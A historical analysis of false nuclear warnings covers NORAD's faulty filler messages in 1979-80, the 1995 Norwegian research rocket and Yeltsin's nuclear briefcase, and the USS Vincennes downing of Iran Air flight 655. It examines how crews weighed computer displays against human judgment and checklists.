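NORAD sent messages to the other posts continuously, so that everyone would know at once if a line failed. The engineers had given these filler messages the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty circuit randomly replaced some zeros with 2s, so 000 could become 002 or 200, and 0000 could become 2020. The errors also reached the posts at random, so SAC and the Pentagon saw different attacks.

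NORAD's own screens showed no attack because the error arose after the data had left its analysis computers. NORAD had no display of what it was sending out, so its officers could only keep telling the other posts that the sensors had detected no attack.

The explanation is incomplete. Podvig points out that a circuit writing 2s does not account for the 9,000 missiles shown on 28 May or the 6 shown on 6 June. Brown reported in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence. The 6 June alarm may have been a successful reproduction of the fault, but later tests evidently failed to repeat it.

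NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. It added software to check that outgoing messages matched the incoming data, and a screen that showed its staff what they were sending. It switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. In August 1980, Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* that the system behind the June alarms was no longer the primary source of warning data for the other command centres.

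### Why SAC acted on the display

At 2:25 SAC's duty controller had a NORAD display showing submarine-launched missiles and a direct display, fed by the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, showing none. He ordered the engines started despite this conflict and, if Hart and Goldwater are right about the telephone call, after NORAD had told SAC that it had no sign of a launch.

His instructions explain why. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers and tankers on *any* indication of a missile attack. He had to follow them however clear the sensor data were, so the engine start was deference in the strict sense. The blame belongs more to whoever wrote the instruction than to him. After the June alarms, SAC required the duty officer to compare the direct data with NORAD's under most conditions before sending out the crews.

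Podvig blames the checklists more broadly. He argues that if events went as the documents describe, nobody should have called a display conference on either day, let alone a threat assessment conference. The operators' checklists had no option for "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this", and the operators apparently did not feel free to invent one. He wrote the reconstruction with AI in mind, but his conclusion that having a human in the loop does not guarantee anything applies to these ordinary computers too.

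I would not read the night as pure rule-following, though.

 

At 2:31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, ten times as many as before, but the documents record no second order to start engines. The crews stayed in their aircraft with the engines off. So within about six minutes of the first alarm, somebody at SAC had stopped believing the display. That took some judgment, because BMEWS data reached SAC only through NORAD, which Podvig notes left SAC with no direct radar signal to compare with this second warning. The satellites should still have offered a check, since they would also have detected intercontinental missile launches.

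Hart and Goldwater did not settle how far controllers should rely on checklists rather than judgment. They wrote that in a real attack, controllers under great pressure would need procedures prepared in advance. But they doubted that any checklist could cover every scenario, and asked whether training gave controllers the right balance between following the list and using their judgment. They had noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts identified the data as false. Their main worry, the opposite of Podvig's, was whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Podvig replies that this worry can itself distort judgment. An operator who expects an enemy to send confusing data before an attack cannot be much reassured by a confusing display.

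GAO's auditors concentrated on equipment and management. They attributed the failures of November and June to errors in operating procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages, and considered them preventable. They thought some false indications from the sensors were unavoidable, because no system can cover every exception. Senators Hart and Goldwater had complained that the military bought warning computers under the same slow rules as payroll computers, but GAO found no evidence that those rules had caused the failures or the delays in NORAD's computer programme. It blamed the delays on fragmented management and an order to use standard military computers that did not suit NORAD's work.

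In 1985 GAO reported that false events were continuing despite the fixes, and that NORAD's computers and those at other commands still processed data differently.

### Was starting the engines harmless?

Hart and Goldwater's view that the engine starts were prudent holds up if the false display was the only evidence. If losing the bombers on the ground would be 10,000 times as bad as starting their engines for nothing, crews should start engines whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 10,000. In the earlier example, a lone peacetime alarm was real one time in 1,000, which is about ten times that threshold.

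The direct display changes the result. Suppose the satellites catch 99% of attacks and show nothing. The chance of an attack then falls about a hundredfold, to roughly 1 in 100,000, and the crews should stay in their barracks. These numbers are invented, and a planner could object that an enemy might have disabled the satellites. But the example shows how much information a rule can lose by ignoring the second display, even when the precaution does little harm.

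Podvig accepts that starting the engines was arguably reversible and not escalatory on its own. He finds it harder to excuse on 6 June, when everyone knew the system was generating errors, and harder still to excuse the 13 minutes SAC waited after the conference ended.

Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond to it, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official would not rule it out, saying "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm, or if U.S.-Soviet relations had been worse, American officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers.

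Brown remained confident, in public and in private, in what he called "human safeguards". He told Carter that a malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". According to the National Security Archive, he also told the president after the three incidents of May and June that he considered the situation "very serious".

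### The call to Brzezinski

The most famous story about these alarms comes from Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary. He heard it from Brzezinski and retold it in his 1996 memoir, *From the Shadows*. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets, and to check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. One minute before he intended to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

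Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which points to 9 November 1979, and in 2012 the National Security Archive assigned the story to that date. Several details fit 3 June 1980 better. SAC's first false warning that night came at 2:25 a.m., and its count rose from 200 to 2,020, close to the tenfold jump in the story. SAC's crews also started their engines that night, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated in November. Odom followed the June conference and called it "eerie".

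A June date has problems too. Odom had joined the calls of October 1979 and March 1980 at the threat assessment conference level, but in June that conference began only after NORAD had judged the data false, and it lasted eight minutes. Three calls reporting a growing attack are hard to fit into eight minutes, unless somebody had alerted Odom earlier. Gates or Brzezinski may have merged the two alarms into one account.

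The documents confirm that Odom took such calls at night and that Brzezinski was next in line to hear of a serious one, but none of the documents described here records the three calls themselves. Press reports at the time said that officials had not thought the November warning urgent enough to notify top leaders. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about this in a message to Carter. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. The Archive suspects that officials kept the call from reporters to avoid frightening the public. Brown's top secret memorandum to Carter does not mention the call either, though Brown was describing the warning system and may not have known about the call.

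Brzezinski probably received a frightening call, but the date is uncertain and the details depend on Gates's memory of Brzezinski's account. If they are right, Brzezinski asked for confirmation, then nearly acted on a larger missile count from the same faulty display. He stopped only when Odom told him that other sensors showed no attack.

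## The Norwegian rocket of 1995: a warning said to have reached a president

If Gates remembered Brzezinski's story correctly, a false warning once came within a minute of reaching an American president. The only false warning said to have reached a head of state was on 25 January 1995, when a Russian early-warning radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway. The next day President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, later called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin.

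### The launch and the notice

The rocket was a Black Brant XII sounding rocket, a type that carries instruments high above the atmosphere and falls back without going into orbit. Norwegian and American scientists launched it at 06:24 UTC from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It had four stages, stood 21 metres tall and weighed about six tons. It flew towards the North Pole, climbed to about 1,500 km and came down in the Arctic seas after 23 minutes.

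Norway's foreign ministry had written to every embassy in Oslo on 21 December 1994. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), Podvig's website, has published the letter. It gave a launch period of 15 January to 10 February, between five in the morning and noon, because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions. It announced one Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets, and gave coordinates for the sea areas where each stage would fall. The last area was centred less than 500 km from the North Pole.

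The letter was a warning to shipping. The ministry did not say how high or fast the rocket would fly, or that it was larger than anything Andøya had launched before. A radar officer would have had to work that out from the words "four stage configuration" and the distance to the last impact area. The ministry also told the embassies they did not need to reply, so it could not know whether anyone in Moscow had read the letter.

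Besides writing to the embassies, Norway sent a notice to airmen over the international aviation network and made radio announcements to ships on the day of the launch, according to Andrew Higgins's *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, a newspaper report from the following week. A Russian scientist was visiting the range when the rocket went up.

Nobody has established what happened to the message. Chatham House cites one claim that Russia's foreign ministry never passed it to the General Staff, while a US senator said that it got lost in the mail. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project suggests that officials may have registered the letter without noticing that this rocket would be bigger. Andøya had launched more than 600 rockets without trouble, and the operators may have expected another small one. In that case, delivering the letter properly would not have prevented the alarm.

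### Why the track looked like a missile

The radar that detected the rocket stood near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula in north-western Russia. *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (Wright, 2015) explains why the research rocket looked like a weapon on the radar. Wright was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take nuclear missiles off high alert.

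The radar could measure an object's position and speed, but not its size. It picked up only the rocket's third and fourth stages, whose positions and speeds were close to those expected of the first and second stages of a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. The rocket also dropped its nose cone at about the height and speed at which a Trident would. The software compared the track with its stored examples and identified the rocket as a Trident.

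The rocket's direction made this verdict more alarming. Russian officers worried that an American attack might begin with a single nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would blind their radars and hide the main launch. According to Wright, the rocket's path could have carried a warhead to a suitable place for such an explosion. The argument that served Petrov best in 1983, that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, was weaker here because the attack the Russians feared would start with one.

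Comparing sensors had exposed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but it would not have helped much here either, because the rocket was real. General Mikhail Kolesnikov, head of the General Staff, said that three tracking stations had followed it. The satellites on duty watched the missile fields in the United States, so they probably provided no information about a launch near Norway.

The officers had to keep watching the track, and Wright says they needed about ten minutes to establish that the rocket was not what it had seemed. Officers from the warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that they had worked this out quickly, because the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen, the Norwegian island far to the north.

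### The Cheget terminal

The Russian nuclear briefcase is a portable communications terminal called Cheget. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have one. The terminals are part of a secure network called Kavkaz, which carries the leaders' conference call after an alarm. If they agree to act, they use their terminals to send the preliminary command, which is not a launch order.

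Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces, wrote in 2003 that the president supplies only permission and an order, and that no missile can leave without the military, starting with the crews at the General Staff's command posts. Popular accounts tend to describe the Cheget as a launch button, an idea he called erroneous. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* says it holds the launch codes for the country's arsenal.

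Outsiders do not know whether a launch order requires one terminal or all three, or whether the president can give the order alone. But opening a Cheget is much closer to joining a conference call than to firing a missile. Podvig points out that even if the leaders talked over Kavkaz that morning, under the standard procedure they could have done no more than send the preliminary command. No account of the incident claims that they sent it.

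### The familiar account

On 26 January, during a visit to the provincial town of Lipetsk, Yeltsin said he had used the briefcase to contact the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that together they had followed the rocket "from beginning to end". Most later accounts rely on this statement.

Other authors added much to the story. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) sets many of the versions side by side. In 1998 David Hoffman wrote in the *Washington Post* that the alarm had set off all three terminals and raised the alert level throughout Russia's strategic forces. In 2013 the arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote that "we believe" senior officers told Yeltsin he had to launch. According to a history page from EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, submarine commanders received orders to prepare for combat.

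Yeltsin himself claimed much less. In the remarks that Russia Matters and Higgins quote, he suggested that "maybe someone decided to test us a bit", but did not say that anyone had advised him to launch or that he had considered it.

Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, gave a more moderate version in 1997. He wrote that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the system up to Yeltsin's briefcase, but that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. According to the Nuclear Museum, former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". EUCOM's page is less reliable. It dates the news to a week after the launch, but a Russian news agency reported the rocket the same afternoon.

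### Reasons to doubt it

That first news report was wrong. Interfax, citing a source in the defence ministry, announced that Russian forces had shot down a rocket fired from northern Europe. Reuters put out a top-priority bulletin, currency traders bought dollars, and a Norwegian bank phoned the head of the Andøya range to ask whether he was responsible. Interfax withdrew the story within an hour, and its editor blamed a senior military source. Podvig notes that Russia had no missile defences in the region.

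The withdrawn report makes other official statements about the rocket harder to trust, though it is not evidence about the briefcase. By that afternoon, someone in the ministry had presented a false alarm as a military success, and Yeltsin did something similar the next day. He complained that the media kept calling the army weak, and boasted that the army had known the rocket's speed, path and landing point within a minute. If that was true, he had no reason to call an emergency conference.

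Yeltsin had a motive to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya was going badly and had embarrassed the Russian army. On 27 January the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested that he had mentioned the briefcase to bring the West to its senses. Some Western military observers in Moscow thought he had made the story up. Officers had a motive too. *Izvestia* reported that the Strategic Rocket Forces were then trying to take over part of the warning and missile defence system, and that the alarm let the system's existing commanders show Yeltsin how useful they were.

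The strongest evidence against the familiar account is a 2014 letter from Bruce Blair, which Podvig cites to show that somebody demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin on 26 January, the day after the launch. If so, the officers could have staged a conference for him using the previous day's events, and Yeltsin could have believed part of what he said.

Podvig also relies on an oral history workshop held in London for the twentieth anniversary. *The closest we came to nuclear war* (Pelopidas, 2016) describes it as the first meeting of Norwegian, American and Russian participants in the event. Pelopidas found that people remember the event in two conflicting ways, one alarmist and one untroubled. Podvig concludes from Pelopidas's report on the workshop that no knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January.

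These grounds are not overwhelming. The demonstration rests on a private letter, and people who know what happened on a secret network may have good reasons to stay silent. Podvig has also changed his mind somewhat. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (PONARS Eurasia, 2005), he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2020 he thought it had probably stopped at the command centre of the early-warning army. In his 2025 paper he says only that word of the launch seems to have reached "some command center in Moscow".

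Even so, the sceptics are probably right that Yeltsin did not confer over the Cheget while the rocket was in the air. He is the only person known to have claimed first-hand that he used it that day, and he had a lot to gain from saying so. Sokov's account is the best evidence against the sceptics because he had worked in the foreign ministry, but he left in 1992 and so was not describing something he had seen. Russia has never released records that would settle the question.

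### What the case could show about a leader

If Yeltsin did use the terminal, this is the only known case of a head of state handling a live warning, and he handled it sensibly by talking to his commanders, watching the track and waiting. It is harder to say whether he deliberated. If the generals were already telling him that the rocket was flying away, he had nothing to decide. If Cirincione is right that they urged him to launch, Yeltsin rejected expert advice with only minutes left, which would be strong evidence that a leader can doubt a warning. But Cirincione presents this only as a belief, and the Russian officials whom Hoffman interviewed dismissed the danger.

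Many people in the 1990s suspected that Russia had a "dead hand", a system that would launch missiles automatically. In PONARS Eurasia's *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, Sokov argued that no such system existed, because it would have fired in 1995. His argument holds for a system that fires on a warning alone, but not for the Soviet reserve command post, which no false alarm could have set off without real nuclear explosions.

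If Yeltsin did not use the terminal, the case looks more like the 1983 false alarm. A computer produced a wrong assessment, and officers in the warning system corrected it before any leader had to decide. There would then be no known example of a head of state making a decision in response to a live warning, and predictions about how a leader would behave would have to rest on other evidence.

### Why it was an easy case

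Either way, the alarm came at a favorable time. In 1994 Yeltsin had agreed with the United States and Britain to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other, and he had made a similar pledge with China. Wright says that Russian military leaders doubted from the start that they were seeing an attack.

The evidence also improved as they waited, because if the rocket was meant to blind the radars, a mass launch should have followed within minutes. In the earlier invented example, a lone alarm in peacetime had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If only 1 real attack in 100 would go ten minutes without another launch after the first missile, then ten such minutes would lower that chance to about 1 in 100,000. In a crisis, where the chance started at 50%, the same wait would lower it to about 1%.

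Waiting also carried little risk. One missile could not destroy Russia's nuclear forces, and standard procedure was to wait for explosions anyway. A leader who sees hundreds of missiles approaching is in a much worse position, because every minute of tracking makes the attack look more certain and leaves less time to respond. Yeltsin's conduct, even as he described it, is weak evidence of how a leader would act in that situation.

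The 1995 rocket caused an alarm that a calmer procedure could have avoided, and Norway changed how it sends notifications. In January 1999 it launched a similar rocket. The same day, a spokesman for the Strategic Rocket Forces announced that Russian sensors had detected it and confirmed that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time*.

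A Russian president might now have less room to wait. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against Russia or its allies among the grounds for using nuclear weapons. In 2024 the government added data on a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker guessing, and that the underlying procedure has probably not changed.

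## USS Vincennes, 1988: a crew that misread a machine that was right

In 1995 the Russian officers could wait while their evidence improved, but a warship's captain has less time because an attacking aircraft covers five or six nautical miles a minute. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them, but the ship's computers had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along an airline route.

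Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers and missiles and can follow many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Engineers extracted the data from the ship's tapes, and Fogarty's team compared them with the crew's memories. The comparison has gaps because Iran did not supply the flight recorder or the wreckage, and the tapes did not capture what the captain, Will Rogers, and his two senior officers did at their consoles. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added endorsements to the report but disagreed about which mistakes mattered.

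### What the crew expected

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked shipping in the Gulf. American warships began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. That May an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the Pentagon then told commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

The crew of Vincennes had reasons to worry about Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. F-4 fighters had flown from it in April 1988 to join a battle against American forces, and in late June Iran had moved at least one F-14 there. Intelligence reports warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend, and the standing instructions described suicide attacks by aircraft that would behave normally until the last moment. The ship had left for the Gulf at short notice, missed two of the usual preparatory exercises and never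 been in combat.

A standing order also told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so flight 655's first label came from a rule written beforehand. Crist later had the order corrected.

The traffic figures favored an airliner. Airlines had scheduled ten flights from Bandar Abbas for 3 July, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day for the previous eight days. An aircraft taking off there was therefore about ten times as likely to be an airliner as an F-14, before allowing for other fighters or the gun battle nearby. The crew may have missed this because of their experience in the Gulf, where American ships had issued 150 radio challenges in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and 2 to airliners.

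### Seven minutes

The surface fight began when Iranian gunboats fired at Vincennes's helicopter at about 06:15 Greenwich time. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed in and opened fire at 06:43. Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late, on a course towards both ships.

| Time | Airliner's position in the Aegis data | What people did |
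|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | Vincennes labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Vincennes sent its first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator announced a military transponder code and a possible F-14, and another tagged the aircraft as an F-14 on the large display |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Vincennes told the flagship that it would fire at 20 miles. The flagship agreed, but told it to warn the aircraft first |
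| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The frigate USS Sides sent a warning. Rogers began to hear that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 11 miles, over 12,000 feet | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile left the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missile hit the airliner |

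By Fogarty's count, about 3 minutes and 40 seconds passed between Rogers first hearing of the aircraft as a possible threat and his decision to fire. The missile left 17 seconds after he turned the key. Crist thought the real choice took less than one minute, as the aircraft came within about ten miles. The ship's missiles would have become less effective at closer range, and an Iranian fighter could have fired a Maverick missile from as far away as 13 miles.

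During those four minutes, Rogers considered the boats a more immediate danger than the aircraft and kept his own display on them. One of the ship's guns jammed at 06:50, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. Books and equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fought the ship.

At about 06:51 an officer stood up and told Rogers and the air warfare officer that the aircraft was possibly a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. An operator had checked the airline timetable when the aircraft first appeared, but it listed flight 655 for 06:20, and nobody matched the late departure to the listing.

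The two American ships sent nine warnings and got no answer. Rogers and Crowe both treated the silence as a sign of danger. Five warnings went out on a military distress frequency, and crews entering the Gulf had been briefed that airliners would not answer on it. The other four used the international distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to it because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. Most of the warnings described the aircraft by course and speed, and one called it an "Iranian F-14", so a pilot who heard them might not have known they were meant for him. The last one before the decision, from Sides, quoted the transponder code. Crowe thought the airliner had been significantly negligent in not monitoring the international frequency. Even so, the crew should have expected silence from an airliner almost as much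 as from an attacker.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing all the way to 13,500 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired |
| Speed | 371 to 385 knots in the last 16 miles | Increasing, to about 445 knots |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
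| Route | Inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about 3 miles west of its centre | Off the usual line and veering into an attack position |

The crew were partly right about the speed. The airliner accelerated from 232 knots soon after take-off to 371 knots at 16 miles, as any airliner does while it climbs, and its speed then levelled off.

The figure of 7,800 feet seems to come from after the missile struck. Fogarty worked out that the aircraft fell through that altitude about 33 seconds after the impact, on its way into the sea. At least one sailor remembered it as the aircraft's altitude before it was hit.

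Officials in Washington received the crew's account before the tapes. President Ronald Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" in a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988). Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been outside its corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

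### Where the F-14 came from

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded query. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Mode II is a military mode, and the manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus equipped with it. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used Mode II with the code 1100, so a Mode II reply of 1100 from this aircraft would have been strong evidence that it was a fighter.

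The identification supervisor did see such a reply, but it probably came from somewhere other than the airliner. He queried aircraft with a separate device that picked up replies from a chosen area. Selecting the airliner just after take-off set that area over Bandar Abbas, and he left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship on his screen, but the area stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. Any military aircraft parked there could have answered. A layer of air near the surface was carrying radar and transponder signals much further than usual that day, so a reply from the ground could have reached the ship.

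The main Aegis system attached transponder replies to particular aircraft, and it never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner. Evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14 was therefore available on other consoles. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the others informed about the air picture, queried the aircraft again after the announcement and got only a Mode III reply, but he stayed convinced that the aircraft was an F-14.

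Many of the crew also remembered hearing "F-14" over the internal voice circuits, and several believed it had come from the ship's signals intelligence room. The staff there denied saying it. Fogarty thought they probably had, but Crist noted their denial and gave more weight to the identification supervisor's announcement. Either way, several people heard what sounded like two sources agreeing, but repeating the same mistake added no evidence.

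Crowe did not think the transponder error was critical, because an attacker could send a civil code or none at all. He has a point that a Mode III reply proved little. But the crew took the supposed Mode II reply as a definite identification of the aircraft, and they interpreted what came afterwards to fit it.

### Two aircraft numbered 4474

A radar system records each moving object as a track, with a number, position, speed, altitude and identity label. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. Sides, which was also tracking it, reported it over the ships' data link as 4131. Aegis matched the two reports at 06:48 and used 4131 from then on. Three minutes later a British warship, HMS Manchester, reported a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, as track 4474.

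According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was accurate, but it described an American jet. If this account is right, Rogers received data about the wrong aircraft even though nobody in the exchange misread anything.

The tapes partly support the story. At 06:52 an operator on Vincennes selected the new 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew reported 445 knots for the airliner, which never flew that fast. In her master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) compared the recorded and remembered data statistically and agreed with Rogers that the crew had confused two aircraft. She concluded that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought. Her material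 included interviews with Rogers, who had an interest in this explanation.

Fogarty's report rejects the related idea that two aircraft held the same number at the same time. But Fogarty's timeline shows that the number passed from one aircraft to another, and such a change can mislead somebody who still remembers the number's first use.

The timing limits how much the mix-up can explain. The system dropped the new 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it, by about 06:53:40 at the latest. According to Fogarty, the false reports of a descent began only after 06:53:45. They gave ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles, which matched the airliner and could not have matched a jet 100 miles away. Some sailors remembered the descent starting earlier, between 25 and 20 miles, when the number was still in use. The mix-up may have produced one wrong answer to the captain and helped start the belief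 in a descent, but it does not explain the reports that continued until the missile launch. Fogarty's timeline does not record Rogers's question.

### Stress, the display and the organisation

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why people had reported the opposite of what their screens showed. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. The tactical information coordinator believed an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings. He repeated his reports at every gap on the voice circuit and was shouting by the end. Crist argued that he could not have been reading his display, because it showed the altitude rising.

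Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The coordinator might have confused the range with the altitude, or he might have called out only the range, which others took for the altitude. The range was falling steadily, so either mistake would have made the aircraft sound as if it were diving. Neither explanation requires distorted perception, though stress makes both mistakes more likely.

Gene Rochlin, who studied how organisations use technology, and psychologists who testified to Congress also blamed the display and how the crew had divided its work. Fogarty's own findings support both criticisms.

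The four large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console. The readout did not show whether altitude was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare each reading with the one before from memory. The large screen in front of the air warfare officer also showed the airway as a single line, so an aircraft three miles from the centre of a 20-mile corridor appeared to have left it.

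Crowe visited a mock-up of the system and thought a captain needed a way to separate the crucial information from the rest. He suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. Fogarty recommended an option to display altitude on that screen and a way to make the listening patch follow the selected aircraft.

Rogers had also moved his most trusted air warfare officer to a seat beside him, where the officer directed air defence for both the whole force and the ship and talked to the flagship by radio. A less experienced officer took over the post that normally checked the air picture, but in practice he mostly operated a console. As the aircraft approached, he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while the system prompted him to select a weapon, and another operator asked more than twenty times for permission to aim. According to Crist, the change removed a second check on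 what the captain heard, but it was still a sound tactical decision.

The trusted officer did not check either. He passed on the petty officers' reports without looking at the correct altitude on the console in front of him. He later told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* named a Commander Lustig as the officer faulted for not verifying what he told the captain. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered the one administrative censure withdrawn, in a memorandum that the U.S. Department of Defense released with the officer's name removed.

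Stress and poor design could both have contributed to the mistake. A tired, frightened crew makes more mistakes, and a better display would have made this one harder to make and easier to notice. Fogarty recommended a study of stress, and the Navy later ran a research programme on decisions under pressure.

### What the captain of Sides thought

USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes, with older and less capable radar. Its captain, David Carlson, noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat because it was not heading for his ship, it was sending no fighter radar signals, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

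The inquiry recorded only that Carlson thought the contact a "non-threat". The Naval History and Heritage Command goes further and says that he judged it to be an airliner. He assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own, so he kept his assessment to himself. The U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study* suggests that he realized it was an airliner only as the wreckage fell. He clearly doubted that the aircraft was dangerous, but it is less certain that he had identified it before the launch.

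Two sailors on Sides said they had identified the aircraft as a regular "haj" flight, the crews' nickname for the scheduled run across the Gulf, and had told the officer in charge of the combat information centre, who did not remember hearing it. Another man described growing excitement and yelling in the centre about a commercial aircraft.

If Carlson had spoken up, Rogers would have had perhaps a minute to consider his warning. He might have ignored it, since he had already heard the same suggestion from one of his own officers. But a second captain with his own radar would have been a separate source, unlike the people talking on Vincennes's circuits.

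### Whether the crew obeyed the computer

Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his computer system. That information conflicted with the crew's reports, and the officers believed the crew. This was the reverse of automation bias, although people often cite Vincennes as a case of sailors who obeyed a computer.

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an F-14 either. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to recognise aircraft types. One sailor made the identification and another typed it into the display. Everyone could then see the F-14 label on the large screen, and Crist called the entry a "positive, authoritative identification". The crew did defer in the sense that they trusted the label without asking who had entered it or on what evidence, but the mistake behind it was human.

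The identification supervisor's error is the best example of misplaced trust in a device. He took a Mode II reply on his separate console to be from the selected aircraft, because the layout of the equipment made it appear so. The reply was probably genuine, but he was wrong to connect it to flight 655.

Two officers on other ships deferred to Aegis in a different way. Carlson kept quiet because he thought Vincennes could see more. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who approved the engagement from the flagship in Bahrain, had no usable live data to check the report against. Fogarty wrote that Less relied partly on his confidence in Rogers and partly on the capability of Aegis. Both officers trusted the system's reputation and assumed the crew of Vincennes were passing on what it showed. Meanwhile, Aegis was automatically sending correct altitudes over the data link, including 10,500 feet at 06:53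 and 12,500 feet a minute later.

There is good evidence that Rogers deliberated, though it is hard to be sure. He had told the flagship he would fire at 20 miles, and when the aircraft reached that range, his air warfare officer recommended firing. Rogers waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He later listed more than a dozen reasons for firing, some of them accurate. He seems to have been open to evidence, but the decisive evidence he heard was false.

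Crowe's defence of Rogers weakens this conclusion. Crowe argued that neither the false F-14 identification nor the missing Mode II signal made a critical difference, and that the report of a descent was probably not decisive. In his view, the crew would have treated any unidentified aircraft the same way if it approached from Iran without answering warnings. If Crowe was right, no evidence the crew could have found in the time available would have stopped the launch, and Rogers was closer to confirming the standing order than to deliberating. Crist, however, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

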